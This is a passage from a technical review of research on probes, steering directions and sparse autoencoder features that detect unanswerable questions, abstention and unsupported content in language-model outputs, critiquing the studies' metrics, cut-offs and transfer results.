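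The comparison with the classifier is less fair after recalibration, because Lavi and colleagues gave the direction a new cut-off for each dataset but left the classifier with its old one. With the new cut-offs, the direction was significantly more accurate than the classifier in 11 of 12 transfers on Llama and 10 of 12 on Gemma, up from 7 of 12 on each model. The classifier might have improved with new cut-offs too. When trained on MuSiQue, it flags only 11.4% of Llama's unanswerable SQuAD questions, which could well be due to a misplaced cut-off. Reporting AUROC for both methods on every pair of datasets would have settled this.

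Recalibration also needs labels from the new setting, and Lavi and colleagues had 800 labelled questions for each dataset. Far fewer might be enough, since recalibration sets only one number. Without labels, a researcher could shift the new scores until their average matches the old one. This assumes that the new data contains the same share of unanswerable questions, but that share is usually unknown in a real application. Recalibrating for summaries is harder, because someone would first have to decide which requests count as unanswerable.

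### The errors that remain

Lavi and colleagues sorted 100 of the direction's errors by hand, 50 from SQuAD and 50 from Natural Questions, with equal numbers labelled answerable and unanswerable. They attributed 53 to the direction itself and 26 to wrong labels. In another 12, the answer appeared in the passage but not clearly as an answer to the question. Six involved faulty grammar or wording, and three examples made sense only with the article's title, which the model had not received.

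The direction was at fault in 34 of the 50 SQuAD errors but only 19 of the 50 from Natural Questions, where 18 labels were wrong. For example, a question about where the ileum is located in the body was paired with a substitute paragraph describing it as the third and final part of the small intestine, so the label "unanswerable" looks wrong. Choosing substitute paragraphs for their similarity to the question naturally leads to such labeling errors.

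If the same proportions held for all of Llama's errors on Natural Questions, correcting the labels would raise accuracy from about 79% to about 86%. That estimate is too high, because the direction's predictions must also have matched some wrong labels, and correcting those labels would turn the matches into errors. Lavi and colleagues examined only errors, so we can't tell from their sample how many such matches there are.

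### Matters of opinion and false premises

In a next test, closer to open-ended requests, Lavi and colleagues applied their existing directions to SelfAware and CREPE, two collections of questions that come without a passage. SelfAware mixes factual questions with ones that have no settled answer, for example because they are philosophical or subjective, or involve too many variables. CREPE contains questions from online forums, and some of the questions assume something false. "Why does the Harwick library open on Sundays?" would be such a question, since the library opens only from Tuesday to Saturday.

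| Direction from | SelfAware, old cut-off | SelfAware, new cut-off | CREPE, old cut-off | CREPE, new cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 56.7 | 74.5 | 46.0 | 61.9 |
| RepLiQA | 54.1 | 78.7 | 36.9 | 61.2 |
| Natural Questions | 56.7 | 74.3 | 42.7 | 60.4 |
| MuSiQue | 46.0 | 71.3 | 35.6 | 59.1 |

Lavi and colleagues report these numbers as F1 scores but don't give a chance baseline, the type of F1, or the share of questions that were unanswerable. If they used the macro-average, as in their main results, the baseline is 50, because guessing without information can't score higher, whatever the mix of classes. Suppose a share *p* of questions is unanswerable and a guesser flags a share *q* as unanswerable at random. For the unanswerable class, its precision is *p* and its recall is *q*, so F1 is at most (*p* + *q*)/2. For the answerable class, F1 is at most (2 − *p* − *q*)/2. The macro-average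 is the mean of the two F1 scores, so it is at most one half, or 50%.

With recalibrated cut-offs, the directions score 21 to 29 points above chance on SelfAware and 9 to 12 points above chance on CREPE. With the old cut-offs, they score close to chance on SelfAware and below chance on CREPE. So the ranking carries over fairly well to SelfAware and weakly to CREPE, but the classifier doesn't carry over to either dataset unless its cut-offs are recalibrated.

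The interpretation changes if the scores are for the unanswerable class alone. SelfAware has 1,031 unanswerable questions out of 3,369, so flagging every question as unanswerable would score 47 on the full set. On a balanced sample, it would score 67. The SelfAware results would still beat both figures, but the CREPE results would fall below 67.

CREPE is also a harder case in principle. A good reply to the Sunday question corrects the premise using available information, whereas a SQuAD passage lacks the information needed to answer an unanswerable question. SelfAware's unanswerable questions include philosophical ones, which a model can discuss at length but more text would not settle. If a direction computed from missing facts also picks out such questions, it may be detecting something broader, such as the model's tendency to decline.

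### Missing information or the decision to abstain?

Several features of the method favour directions that track abstention. Lavi and colleagues chose each direction by how strongly it made the model write "un", and they offered the word "unanswerable" in every prompt. They read the hidden state just before the reply began. With this prompt, Llama declined to answer between 41.9% and 89.1% of unanswerable questions, depending on the dataset. The average hidden state for unanswerable questions therefore partly reflects cases where the model was about to decline, and subtracting the average for answerable ones may leave much of that abstention signal in the direction.

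Steering along the direction has a strong effect. Lavi and colleagues added it to the hidden state at strengths from −2 to 2:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha \hat{v}$$

Another model, GPT-4o mini, judged whether each reply was an abstention. At full positive strength the models abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions and on 95.2% of answerable ones, averaged over datasets. At full negative strength, they abstained on 19.4% and 2.0%. (The formula as printed scales the direction to length 1, but α is probably a multiple of the original vector. Sadeghi and Becker's measurements at a different layer of the same Gemma model imply that its states vary over distances in the thousands, so a push of length 2 would hardly register.)

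The 95.2% result shows that the direction affects the reply, but we would expect it whether the direction encodes abstention or missing information. Although those passages do contain the answer, adding a direction that encodes missing information would make the model's internal state indicate that the answer is missing, and a model instructed to reply "unanswerable" in such cases would do so. At negative strength, the models still declined unanswerable questions far more often than answerable ones, so they probably had other information about answerability that the subtraction didn't remove.

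*Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) reports a steering direction that clearly does not track whether the context answers the question. The experiment used multiple-choice questions about social groups, and the context settled the answer to only some of them. Steering moved answers to "unknown" on 23.1% of the unsettled questions and 20.8% of the settled ones. On settled questions about religion, accuracy fell from 48.4% to 8.4%. In a separate test on questions about age, an instruction encouraging abstention raised the "unknown" rate from 2.1% to 23.4% without steering. The hint in Slobodkin and colleagues' tests raised refusals in a similar way.

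Different kinds of refusal also appear to share a component. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) computed a difference-in-means direction for each of three reasons to decline: an ambiguous question, a question about something that doesn't exist, and a harmful request. Each direction came from 64 pairs of prompts that shared a template and differed only in the part that gave a reason to decline. Adding any of the three to Qwen3-4B's hidden states made it decline more answerable questions of the same type, while random directions had no systematic effect.

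Some effects also carried over between the missing-knowledge and harmful-request directions. Subtracting the harmful-request direction led the model to name an actress for a film character it had not recognised before. Harmful requests aren't missing any information, so whatever the two directions share is more likely to concern declining to answer. The shared part is small, however. Their cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.19. That is well outside the range of about ±0.02 for random directions in this model, but the shared part accounts for less than 4% of either vector's squared length. Itai and colleagues leave open what their directions represent.

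Other results suggest that the direction detects missing information. On RepLiQA, Llama declined 41.9% of the unanswerable questions, while the direction flagged 96.1% of them and only 3.3% of the answerable ones. Llama therefore answered at least 54% of the unanswerable questions even though the direction flagged them. A direction that detected only the final decision to decline could not have flagged those questions. The direction could still be detecting a tendency to decline that was too weak to determine the reply.

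A small 2026 experiment on Llama 3.1 8B separates answerability from abstention more sharply. It used the full SelfAware dataset, and a second model judged whether each reply was an abstention. A linear probe at layer 15 distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. Yet the model declined 24% of the unanswerable questions and 27% of the answerable ones. Because its abstentions were almost unrelated to the answerability labels, a difference in means computed from those labels could contain very little information about abstention.

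The experimenters computed that difference and measured where each question lay along it, with negative values on the unanswerable side:

| Question | Model's behaviour | Number | Average position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Answered | 1,696 | +1.43 |
| Answerable | Declined | 641 | +1.56 |
| Unanswerable | Declined | 252 | −1.47 |
| Unanswerable | Answered | 780 | −1.82 |

The unanswerable questions that the model answered lie furthest to the negative side, about a third of a standard deviation beyond those it declined. Answerable questions show the same pattern more weakly. If the direction encoded a tendency to abstain, the declined questions should lie further to the negative side than the answered ones.

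This is good evidence that a label-based direction need not encode abstention, but weaker evidence about whether the direction encodes missing information. SelfAware's answerable questions come from trivia collections, and its unanswerable ones are often philosophical or hypothetical. A direction that encoded this difference in subject and style would separate them just as well. The experimenters also measured positions along the direction for the same questions they had used to compute it, and they didn't test whether steering along it changes the replies.

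The result also does not carry over directly to Lavi and colleagues' directions, which came from a prompt that tied the label to the model's behaviour. One way to tell whether those directions reflect missing information or abstention would be to keep the passages and questions but tell the model to guess when the passage has no answer. The signal should mostly disappear if it reflects abstention, but remain if it reflects missing information. Slobodkin and colleagues' probes still worked with a plain prompt that rarely led to a refusal, so the directions might too. A signal of missing information could still be useful for summaries, but a signal of abstention would have little to detect because a model almost never declines to write one.

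### Sparse autoencoder features on Gemma 2

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, reached a less favourable conclusion about transfer. They compared linear probes with features from a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of components:

$$h \approx b + \sum_k f_k d_k$$

Each *d* is a fixed direction, and each *f* measures how active that feature is. Training keeps nearly all the *f* values at zero for any one input. The autoencoder learns its features without labels, so one of them might be a general feature for answerability. Heindrich and colleagues used autoencoders with about 131,000 features at layers 20 and 31 of the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2.

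They searched for the features that best predicted answerability on 2,000 SQuAD questions, reading them at the last token. For each of the best features, they fitted only a scale and an offset, while the linear probes used the full hidden state from the same layer. On new SQuAD questions, the probes were right 85% to 90% of the time and the best single features about 80%.

Heindrich and colleagues then tested both on four other kinds of question. IDK asks about very short passages, such as "Where was the arrest?" after a passage that mentions an arrest but no place. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions, and its unanswerable examples pair a question with a passage from a different item. The equation set gives values for some variables and asks for a result that may depend on an undefined one, such as *n* × *t* when only *n* and *u* have values. In the celebrity set, a short article mentions either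 a well-known actor or an invented person, and the question asks for that person's age.

Both methods did well on the equations at layer 31 but considerably worse at layer 20. On IDK, a few features matched the linear probe, which is mildly encouraging because IDK's unanswerable example has no near miss like those SQuAD's crowdworkers wrote. A few features also did well on the celebrity questions, where the linear probe did badly, but the features did badly on BoolQ. When Heindrich and colleagues trained on BoolQ instead, the results were often much worse. Combining up to five features improved accuracy on SQuAD but didn't beat the best single feature elsewhere.

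When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they found a feature that classified it with more than 80% accuracy, so the failures were not due to a lack of suitable features. But at layer 20, the good features for BoolQ, equations and celebrities differed from those found by searching SQuAD. This suggests that the model may represent different kinds of unanswerability separately, although Heindrich and colleagues also blame the search method and how the autoencoders were trained.

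Heindrich and colleagues' results differ from Lavi and colleagues' partly because the two papers measured performance differently. Heindrich and colleagues report accuracy without setting a new cut-off for each dataset. Lavi and colleagues' directions also did badly on some datasets before recalibration, and their trained classifier was erratic throughout. One of Heindrich and colleagues' results may reflect the same problem. When they retrained the linear probe on ten random samples of SQuAD, accuracy on the other datasets varied strongly, even though the probes pointed in very similar directions. Small differences in direction could have caused this variation, but so could small differences in the cut-off.

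The test questions also differ more. Lavi and colleagues' four main datasets all test whether a passage contains a fact, while the celebrity set tests whether the model knows a fact that the passage never gives. Under the definition of answerability that Lavi and colleagues use, questions about the actor's age and the invented person's age are both unanswerable, so a probe that had learned the definition perfectly would fail this test. Their own scores also dropped when they tested other kinds of unanswerable question, most of all on CREPE.

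The prompts are another possible reason. Heindrich and colleagues used a plain instruction to answer the question, and rewording it in five ways had little effect. Lavi and colleagues' prompt included the same escape word for every dataset, so a general tendency to produce that word could have helped their directions transfer. Testing the difference in means on Heindrich and colleagues' datasets, with a plain prompt and AUROC as the measure, would show how much each of these factors matters.

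*Dr. No* (2026) looked for abstention features in models that answer questions about images. Steering with those features could turn a wrong answer into an abstention when the input resembled the mismatches used to find them. As with text, though, the signal transferred unevenly to other sources of unanswerability.

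## Predicting failure from the prompt, before a response is written

To predict failure on a request such as "Summarise this", a researcher can let the model write the summary, judge it, and train a probe to predict that judgement from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The judgement is needed because checking whether the passage contains the answer can't show that a summary request is unanswerable. This probe is the closest open-ended counterpart to Lavi and colleagues' answerability signal, which they read at almost the same place. But its label describes a response that the probe has no access to, so it can only estimate the risk that the response will fail.

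### Prompt-level risk and response-level grounding

Suppose two models receive the Harwick passage with the request "Summarise this." Model A writes that the library reopened in March 2019 and has a story hour on Saturdays. Model B writes the same and adds that the library has a café. Both had the same prompt, but only B's summary contains an unsupported claim.

If a researcher scores the prompt with a single third model, both summaries get the same score. Separate probes on A and B can give different scores because each model has its own hidden states. Suppose A's score is 0.1 and B's is 0.4. If the probes are well calibrated, A's summaries contain an unsupported claim for about 10 of every 100 prompts with its score, and B's for about 40 of every 100 with its score. That could help someone choose a model or decide which summaries to check. But as with the ten summaries from one prompt,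 neither score shows whether the summary the model wrote contains an unsupported claim.

Real models differ at least this much. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) cites figures from RAGTruth, a benchmark of responses in which annotators have marked unsupported passages. GPT-4 produced unsupported content in 9.3% of its responses, and some weaker models did so in more than half of theirs.

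Even a perfect estimate of each prompt's risk has limited ability to detect bad responses. Suppose model B writes one summary for each of 200 prompts, half with a true risk of 0.4 and half with a true risk of 0.1. We would expect 50 bad summaries (40 and 10) and 150 good ones (60 and 90), which form 7,500 pairs of one bad and one good summary. If the probe gives every prompt its exact risk, the bad summary scores higher in 3,600 pairs and ties in 3,300. Counting ties as half, AUROC is 0.70. A detector that reads the summaries could in principle reach an AUROC of 1.

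This ceiling comes from randomness in the model's word choice. If the model always picks its most probable token, the prompt determines the response, and a probe could in theory predict it perfectly. To do so, the probe would have to capture, from one vector, the effect of everything the model computes while writing. For grounding, Rathmayr and colleagues discard the hidden states over the prompt, because supported and unsupported responses to the same passage share them.

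### Missing context, missing knowledge and difficulty

A probe trained to predict failure can use anything about a prompt that goes along with failure, and responses fail for different reasons.

A model may fail because the context lacks necessary information. No model can tell from the Harwick passage who reads at the story hour, and adding a sentence about Tom Hale would fix this for all of them. The model itself may also lack knowledge. If someone asks when the library reopened and supplies no passage, a model can answer only if it learned the date in training, and models may differ in whether they did. Finally, the task may be hard even when the context is sufficient. The minutes of forty library meetings contain everything needed for a one-page summary, but a model may still attribute one meeting's decision to another.

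A model may fail because the context lacks necessary information, because the model hasn't learned a fact, or because the task is too hard. Only the first is unanswerability in the sense that Slobodkin et al. and Lavi et al. studied. To find out which of these a probe tracks, a researcher could separately add the missing sentence, switch to a model that has learned the fact, or split the task into smaller steps, and see whether the predicted risk falls. Most of the studies below don't do this, so we have to infer what their probes measure from the data.

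### Fifteen kinds of generation task

*LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to predict failure across many kinds of text. The researchers gave Llama 2 7B, now several generations old, prompts from more than 700 datasets in 15 categories, including summarisation, dialogue, translation and question answering. A neural network then used the hidden state at the prompt's last token to predict whether the response would count as hallucinated. The network's dimensions imply more than 90 million weights, so its success doesn't show that a linear probe could extract the same information.

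The response labels came from three automatic measures, and no person checked them. An entailment model judged whether the response followed from the source or from a reference response, Rouge-L measured word overlap with the reference, and QuestEval used questions and answers to compare the response with both the source and the reference. A response counted as faithful if the entailment model accepted it and both other scores were above their medians. It counted as hallucinated if the entailment model rejected it and both scores were below their medians. Mixed cases got no label, so the probe's data probably excluded borderline responses.

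These labels are a poor proxy for grounding. If the reference summary of the Harwick passage covers the reopening and the story hour, a summary about Ruth Penn's reading room could score badly on overlap even though the passage supports every word. Ji and colleagues found the highest hallucination rate in title generation, which they attribute to the lack of a unique standard answer. But a title can differ from the reference without containing anything unsupported.

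The probe's accuracy averaged 84.3% over the 15 categories, with a high of 96.0% for converting numbers. Ji and colleagues also tried to predict Llama 2's failures from the hidden states of a different model, Mistral 7B:

| Task | Accuracy from Llama 2's states (%) | Accuracy from Mistral's states (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 89.0 | 85.4 |
| Question answering | 82.6 | 81.0 |
| Translation | 76.9 | 73.1 |
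| Dialogue | 74.2 | 72.6 |

The 89% on summaries is less encouraging for open-ended text than it first appears, because Mistral's states do nearly as well and Mistral has no access to gaps in knowledge specific to Llama 2. Most of the signal must come from something the two models share, such as similar gaps in their training or an ability to recognise prompts that are hard for models of this size.

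The probe's score could also come from recognising the dataset. The translation category alone pools 394 datasets, with language pairs from Spanish–English to Bengali–Oriya. If Llama 2 usually fails at Bengali–Oriya and usually succeeds at Spanish–English, a probe can score well by identifying the languages, without detecting which sentences Llama 2 is likely to get wrong. This is more plausible because one baseline, perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model, reached 92.1% on turning data into text when applied to the prompt alone, though only 50.4% on translation.

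Ji and colleagues tested how well their probes transfer between tasks. A probe trained on question answering was right 73.3% of the time on unseen question-answering datasets and 65.1% of the time on translation. A probe trained on translation scored 73.8% on new translation datasets but 37.5% on question answering, which is worse than tossing a coin. A misplaced cut-off could explain much of that failure, as with Lavi and colleagues' directions, but Ji and colleagues don't report the AUROC that would settle it. They also didn't test transfer to or from summaries. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) does, using four question-answering and two summarisation datasets.

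### From trivia to word problems

A narrower experiment isolates missing knowledge better. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) asked six models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, trivia questions without a passage. For each model, they averaged the hidden states at the last token of the questions it went on to answer correctly, did the same for those it got wrong, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. All the questions have answers, so this direction can't be tracking unanswerability. The models always chose their most probable token, which removes the randomness in the café example.

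They then applied the trivia direction to other question sets without retraining it. As baselines, they asked each model to state its confidence and trained a classifier on general-purpose embeddings of the question text, which contain no information about the model being tested. The table gives the range of AUROC across the six models.

| Test questions | Trivia direction | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
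|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

The text classifier does better than the direction on trivia for five of the six models, so a model's performance on a trivia question is largely predictable from the question itself. But the direction usually does better on new kinds of factual question. This suggests that the hidden states contain information about the model's own knowledge that carries over between topics, whereas the text classifier learns more about which trivia questions are hard.

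The trivia direction fails on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, although it transferred well to simple sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?" The failure is therefore more likely due to the several steps that a word problem takes than to a gap between factual and arithmetic correctness, as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues describe it. Even Llama 3.3 70B solved only 36.3% of the GSM8K problems, which suggests that the models were answering without working through them. Training on GSM8K itself gave about 65–67% accuracy, compared with 50% for the trivia direction, so the hidden states contain a weak signal for these problems along a different direction.

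The trivia direction may also partly reflect abstention. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted "I don't know" replies as wrong, and the questions that drew these replies lie at the far negative end of the direction. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the direction measures confidence. That is reasonable, but the replies also helped define the "wrong" average, so some of the separation results from how the direction was computed.

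Probes trained on maths problems can predict whether a model will solve them. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained linear probes on the model's internal states just before the response and reached an AUROC of 0.84 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, averaged over three sets of maths problems. A classifier based on the words in the problem reached 0.64. In other cases, surface features can predict success almost as well as probes. On programming problems, the same word-based method scored 0.86 for one model, against 0.91 for the probe. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) also reports that prompt length alone predicts success above chance.

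Lugoloobi and colleagues also separated difficulty for people from difficulty for the model, using competition problems with records of student performance. Probes ranked problems by human difficulty with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, but by the model's own success rate with only 0.40 to 0.64. It may therefore be easier to train a probe to detect which problems look hard than which ones the model will fail. As GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer, its accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. One likely reason is that more of the outcome is decided after the prompt. Long summaries and reports could have the same problem, since a model can go wrong at any point while writing them.

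### Distance from answerable prompts

All these probes learn from examples of failure. Du (2026), in *Geometric Deviation as an Unsupervised Pre-Generation Reliability Signal*, tried to do without them, by measuring how far a prompt lies from a set of prompts known to be answerable. Du averaged the last layer's hidden states over all the prompt's tokens and subtracted the average over all prompts in the run. If *x* is the result and *c* is the average of *x* over the answerable prompts, the score is the cosine distance

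$$d(x) = 1 - \frac{x \cdot c}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert c \rVert}$$

which is 0 if the two vectors point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. A larger distance is supposed to mean a less answerable prompt.

Du tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B on matched pairs of prompts. A maths pair asks for the next prime after 29 and the next prime after the largest prime. A factual pair asks for the currency of Japan and the currency of Atlantis, and a code pair asks what Python returns for the maximum of a list of numbers and of an empty list.

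| Prompts | Pairs | AUROC, three models | *p*, three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 50 | 0.78–0.84 | below 0.0001 |
| Code | 30 | 0.77–0.82 | 0.008–0.155 |
| Factual | 10 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.36–0.57 |

The *p* column gives the probability of a gap in distance at least this large if the labels were random. It is a better guide than AUROC here because Du centred the data by subtracting the overall average. Suppose the answerable code prompts average (3, 1) and the unanswerable ones (1, 1). Subtracting the overall average, (2, 1), leaves (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which point in opposite directions. With equal numbers in each class, this happens however small the original difference was, even if it arose by chance, so the unanswerable prompts tend to be further from *c*. Du's significance test corrects for this by repeating the whole calculation with shuffled labels, but the AUROCs are not corrected.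 The maths result holds up well on this test, while for code only Qwen's result is significant.

The lack of a signal for factual prompts is weaker evidence than it looks. Du argues that ten pairs were enough because ten had revealed the maths effect, but a test that small could easily miss a smaller effect. Du also acknowledges trying only one kind of probe, at the last layer. For maths, the gap was largest in layers 2 to 5, but Du reports no layer-by-layer test for factual prompts.

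It is also unclear what the maths signal measures. In all three models, 19 of the 50 unanswerable maths prompts lay closer to the average factual prompt than to the average maths prompt. One of them asks for 17 multiplied by the current number of moons of Jupiter, which reads partly like a factual question. The distance may simply reflect unusual wording, which Du could not rule out and which would fit the early peak. These prompts also don't lack context, since no added passage could supply the largest prime. They are more like the false-premise questions in CREPE, though the Jupiter question depends on the model's factual knowledge.

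To use this method on summaries, someone would first have to collect requests that reliably lead to grounded summaries. But a passage on an unusual subject might be far from the average of those requests and still be easy to summarise accurately.

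## Probes trained directly on summaries, dialogue and long answers

Researchers can also train a probe on the hidden states over the response, using summaries, dialogue or long answers labeled for errors. If the probe detected those errors, it would show that the hidden states carry a signal of errors in open-ended text, though this may not be the answerability signal.

### Unsupported spans in three kinds of text

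CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, ran an early experiment of this kind with Llama 2 13B, a model now several generations old. The model wrote news summaries, dialogue turns that had to use a given sentence of background knowledge, and restaurant descriptions based on a list of attributes. Annotators marked the smallest spans that would have to change for the source to support the response. For example, if the source supported everything in "The library reopened in 2019 and has a café" except the café, they would mark only the café. Three people labelled each response, and a token counted as unsupported if at least two marked it.

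The annotation rules differed between tasks. In one dialogue about bowling, annotators had to ignore the remark that a feat is "pretty hard" if the rest of the turn used the supplied fact, but mark the whole turn if it contained only that remark. A dialogue probe may therefore partly learn whether the turn uses the fact, which has more to do with following the instruction than with inventing things.

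CH-Wang and colleagues also assembled a set of edited examples. For summaries, they used an existing collection whose creators had altered human-written summaries so that the articles no longer supported them. For the dialogue and restaurant tasks, they kept the human-written response and altered the source. For instance, if the story hour were deleted from the Harwick passage, a correct summary that mentions it would become unsupported.

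### Reading the response token by token

The simplest of their probes is a linear one on each response token's hidden state, so the score can stay low at "2019" and rise at "café". A pooling probe also looks back over the earlier response tokens. It replaces the state of token *i* with a weighted average:

$$\bar{h}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} h_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_j}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{q \cdot h_k}}$$

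Training sets the vector *q*, which determines each token's weight. If a response has two tokens so far and *q* · *h* is 0 for one and 2 for the other, their weights are about 0.12 and 0.88. An ensemble combines 80 such probes. Each of the model's 40 layers has two, one for the output of attention and one for the output of the feed-forward network.

To classify whole responses, a pooling probe reads all the response tokens and predicts whether the response contains any unsupported span. These are the results on responses that Llama 2 wrote itself:

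| | Summaries | Dialogue | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotated responses | 4,684 | 924 | 4,998 |
| Share with unsupported content | 28% | 70% | 54% |
| F1, tuned guessing | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| F1, best other automatic method | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| F1, best single-layer probe | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| F1, ensemble | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| F1, expert annotator | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.79 |

The guessing row gives the score of a random guesser whose flagging rate CH-Wang and colleagues tuned for the best F1. It scores about as well as flagging everything. An F1 of 0.79 on dialogue would be no better than guessing, while 0.75 on summaries is a real improvement over it. The probes beat the guesser on all three tasks, so each kind of text carries a signal that probes can read.

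The comparisons with other methods are biased in the probes' favor. On summaries and restaurant descriptions, the probes were trained on thousands of labels made under the same guidelines as the test labels. The other automatic methods had no such training, and for those that output a score, only the cut-off was tuned. A text classifier trained on the same labels would have shown how much the hidden states contribute, but CH-Wang and colleagues don't include one. The expert, a professional annotator who had not worked on the original labels, could study the training data and got feedback on a pilot round, but also had to check summaries against long articles. One of the simplest baselines, the average log-probability of the response's tokens, scored 0.64 on summaries, so part of the signal is probably the model's uncertainty about its own wording.

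Locating the unsupported words is harder than flagging the response. CH-Wang and colleagues measured this with a version of F1 that gives partial credit. Recall is the average share of each annotated span that the probe predicts, and precision is the average share of each predicted span that annotators marked. The pooling ensemble scored 0.55 on summaries, 0.81 on dialogue and 0.56 on restaurants, compared with 0.31, 0.75 and 0.13 for tuned guessing. On dialogue, the best single-layer linear probe reached 0.77, which is 0.02 above guessing. Annotators seem to have marked nearly all of many dialogue turns, which leaves little to locate.

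Probes reached 95% of their best performance as early as layer 4 and mostly peaked between layers 10 and 20, though on summaries they improved again towards layer 40. Layer 4 is early for a judgement about whether an article supports a claim, so part of the early performance could come from a shallower cue, such as whether the words of the response occur in the source. Attention can match tokens from the first layers on.

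### Edited examples and other tasks

Edited examples are attractive because half of them can contain errors by design, whereas only 28% of Llama 2's own summaries did. But the errors have to resemble the ones models make. CH-Wang and colleagues trained the ensemble on each kind of data and tested it on both:

| Trained on | Tested on | Summaries | Dialogue | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own errors | Model's own errors | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
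| Edited examples | Model's own errors | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Model's own errors | Edited examples | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Edited examples | Edited examples | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

On restaurant text, a probe trained on edited examples is almost perfect on other edited examples but no better than guessing on the model's own errors. On dialogue, it beats guessing by four points. The gain is larger on summaries, where the probe scores 0.66 against 0.43 for guessing, even though the edited training set was smaller.

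In the other direction, probes trained on the model's own errors did well on edited dialogue and restaurant descriptions, where flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.67. On edited summaries the F1 was 0.17, so the probe missed roughly nine in ten of them. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that this may be because the annotation instructions differed between the two sets of summaries. Another possible cause is the probe's cut-off. The edited summaries started as human-written bullet points, while the training summaries were Llama 2's continuations of the article, so the probe may have scored everything in the edited set lower. AUROC would have shown whether it still ranked the summaries correctly.

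The same caution applies to their transfers between tasks, for which they trained every probe on an equal amount of the model's own responses:

| Trained on | Tested on summaries | Tested on dialogue | Tested on restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned guessing | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Summaries | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Dialogue | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| Restaurants | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

CH-Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes generalise poorly from one task to another. Their results support this for dialogue and restaurant descriptions, where probes trained on other tasks score at best a few points above guessing. The summary probe flags almost none of the faulty restaurant descriptions, though this again could be due to the cut-off. On summaries, however, a probe trained on dialogue scores within three points of one trained on summaries, and both score far above guessing.

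On summaries, the transferred probes may mainly detect that the model was unsure, since average log-probability alone scored 0.64, almost as high as the probes. CH-Wang and colleagues leave open whether a consistent signal exists across tasks and suggest training on a larger mixture of tasks to find out, though mixing two hardly helped.

### Contradictions and additions

In the terminology that CH-Wang and colleagues adopt, unsupported content is an intrinsic error if it contradicts the source and an extrinsic error if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. "The Harwick library opens on Sundays" would be intrinsic, because the passage gives Tuesday to Saturday. The claim about the café is extrinsic, even though the café exists. Extrinsic errors are closer to unanswerable questions, since in both cases the source lacks the information that the model supplies, whereas a model can make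 an intrinsic error when the source contains everything it needs.

Extrinsic errors were easier for the probes to detect at every layer. This is what one would expect if the answerability signal has a counterpart in summaries, but the evidence is weak. CH-Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds of error only on edited summaries, where extrinsic errors were 1.8 times as common as intrinsic ones. A difference in frequency alone can produce a gap in F1. For example, if a probe detects 80% of both kinds and wrongly flags 20 of 100 grounded summaries, its F1 is 0.73 with 50 intrinsic errors and 0.79 with 90 extrinsic errors.

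According to *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025), entailment models, another kind of detector, do especially well on intrinsic errors, where the response clearly contradicts the source. This is plausible because researchers train these models to recognise contradictions between two texts.

*The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) also found that the better method depends on the kind of error. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, worked best on extrinsic errors, while scores that combine token probabilities with attention to the input worked best on intrinsic ones. When Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions about passages that contradicted themselves, AUROC was 0.47 for semantic entropy and 0.72 for the best attention score. Semantic entropy can't detect an error when the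 model gives the same wrong answer every time.

These results can't be compared directly with those of CH-Wang and colleagues because the two papers define "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" differently. Hajji and colleagues call an error extrinsic if the model's training data doesn't support it. Their intrinsic errors include answers to SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions, many of which CH-Wang and colleagues would call extrinsic because the passage lacks the answer. Hajji and colleagues also tested only on question answering.

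### An observer model on news and stories

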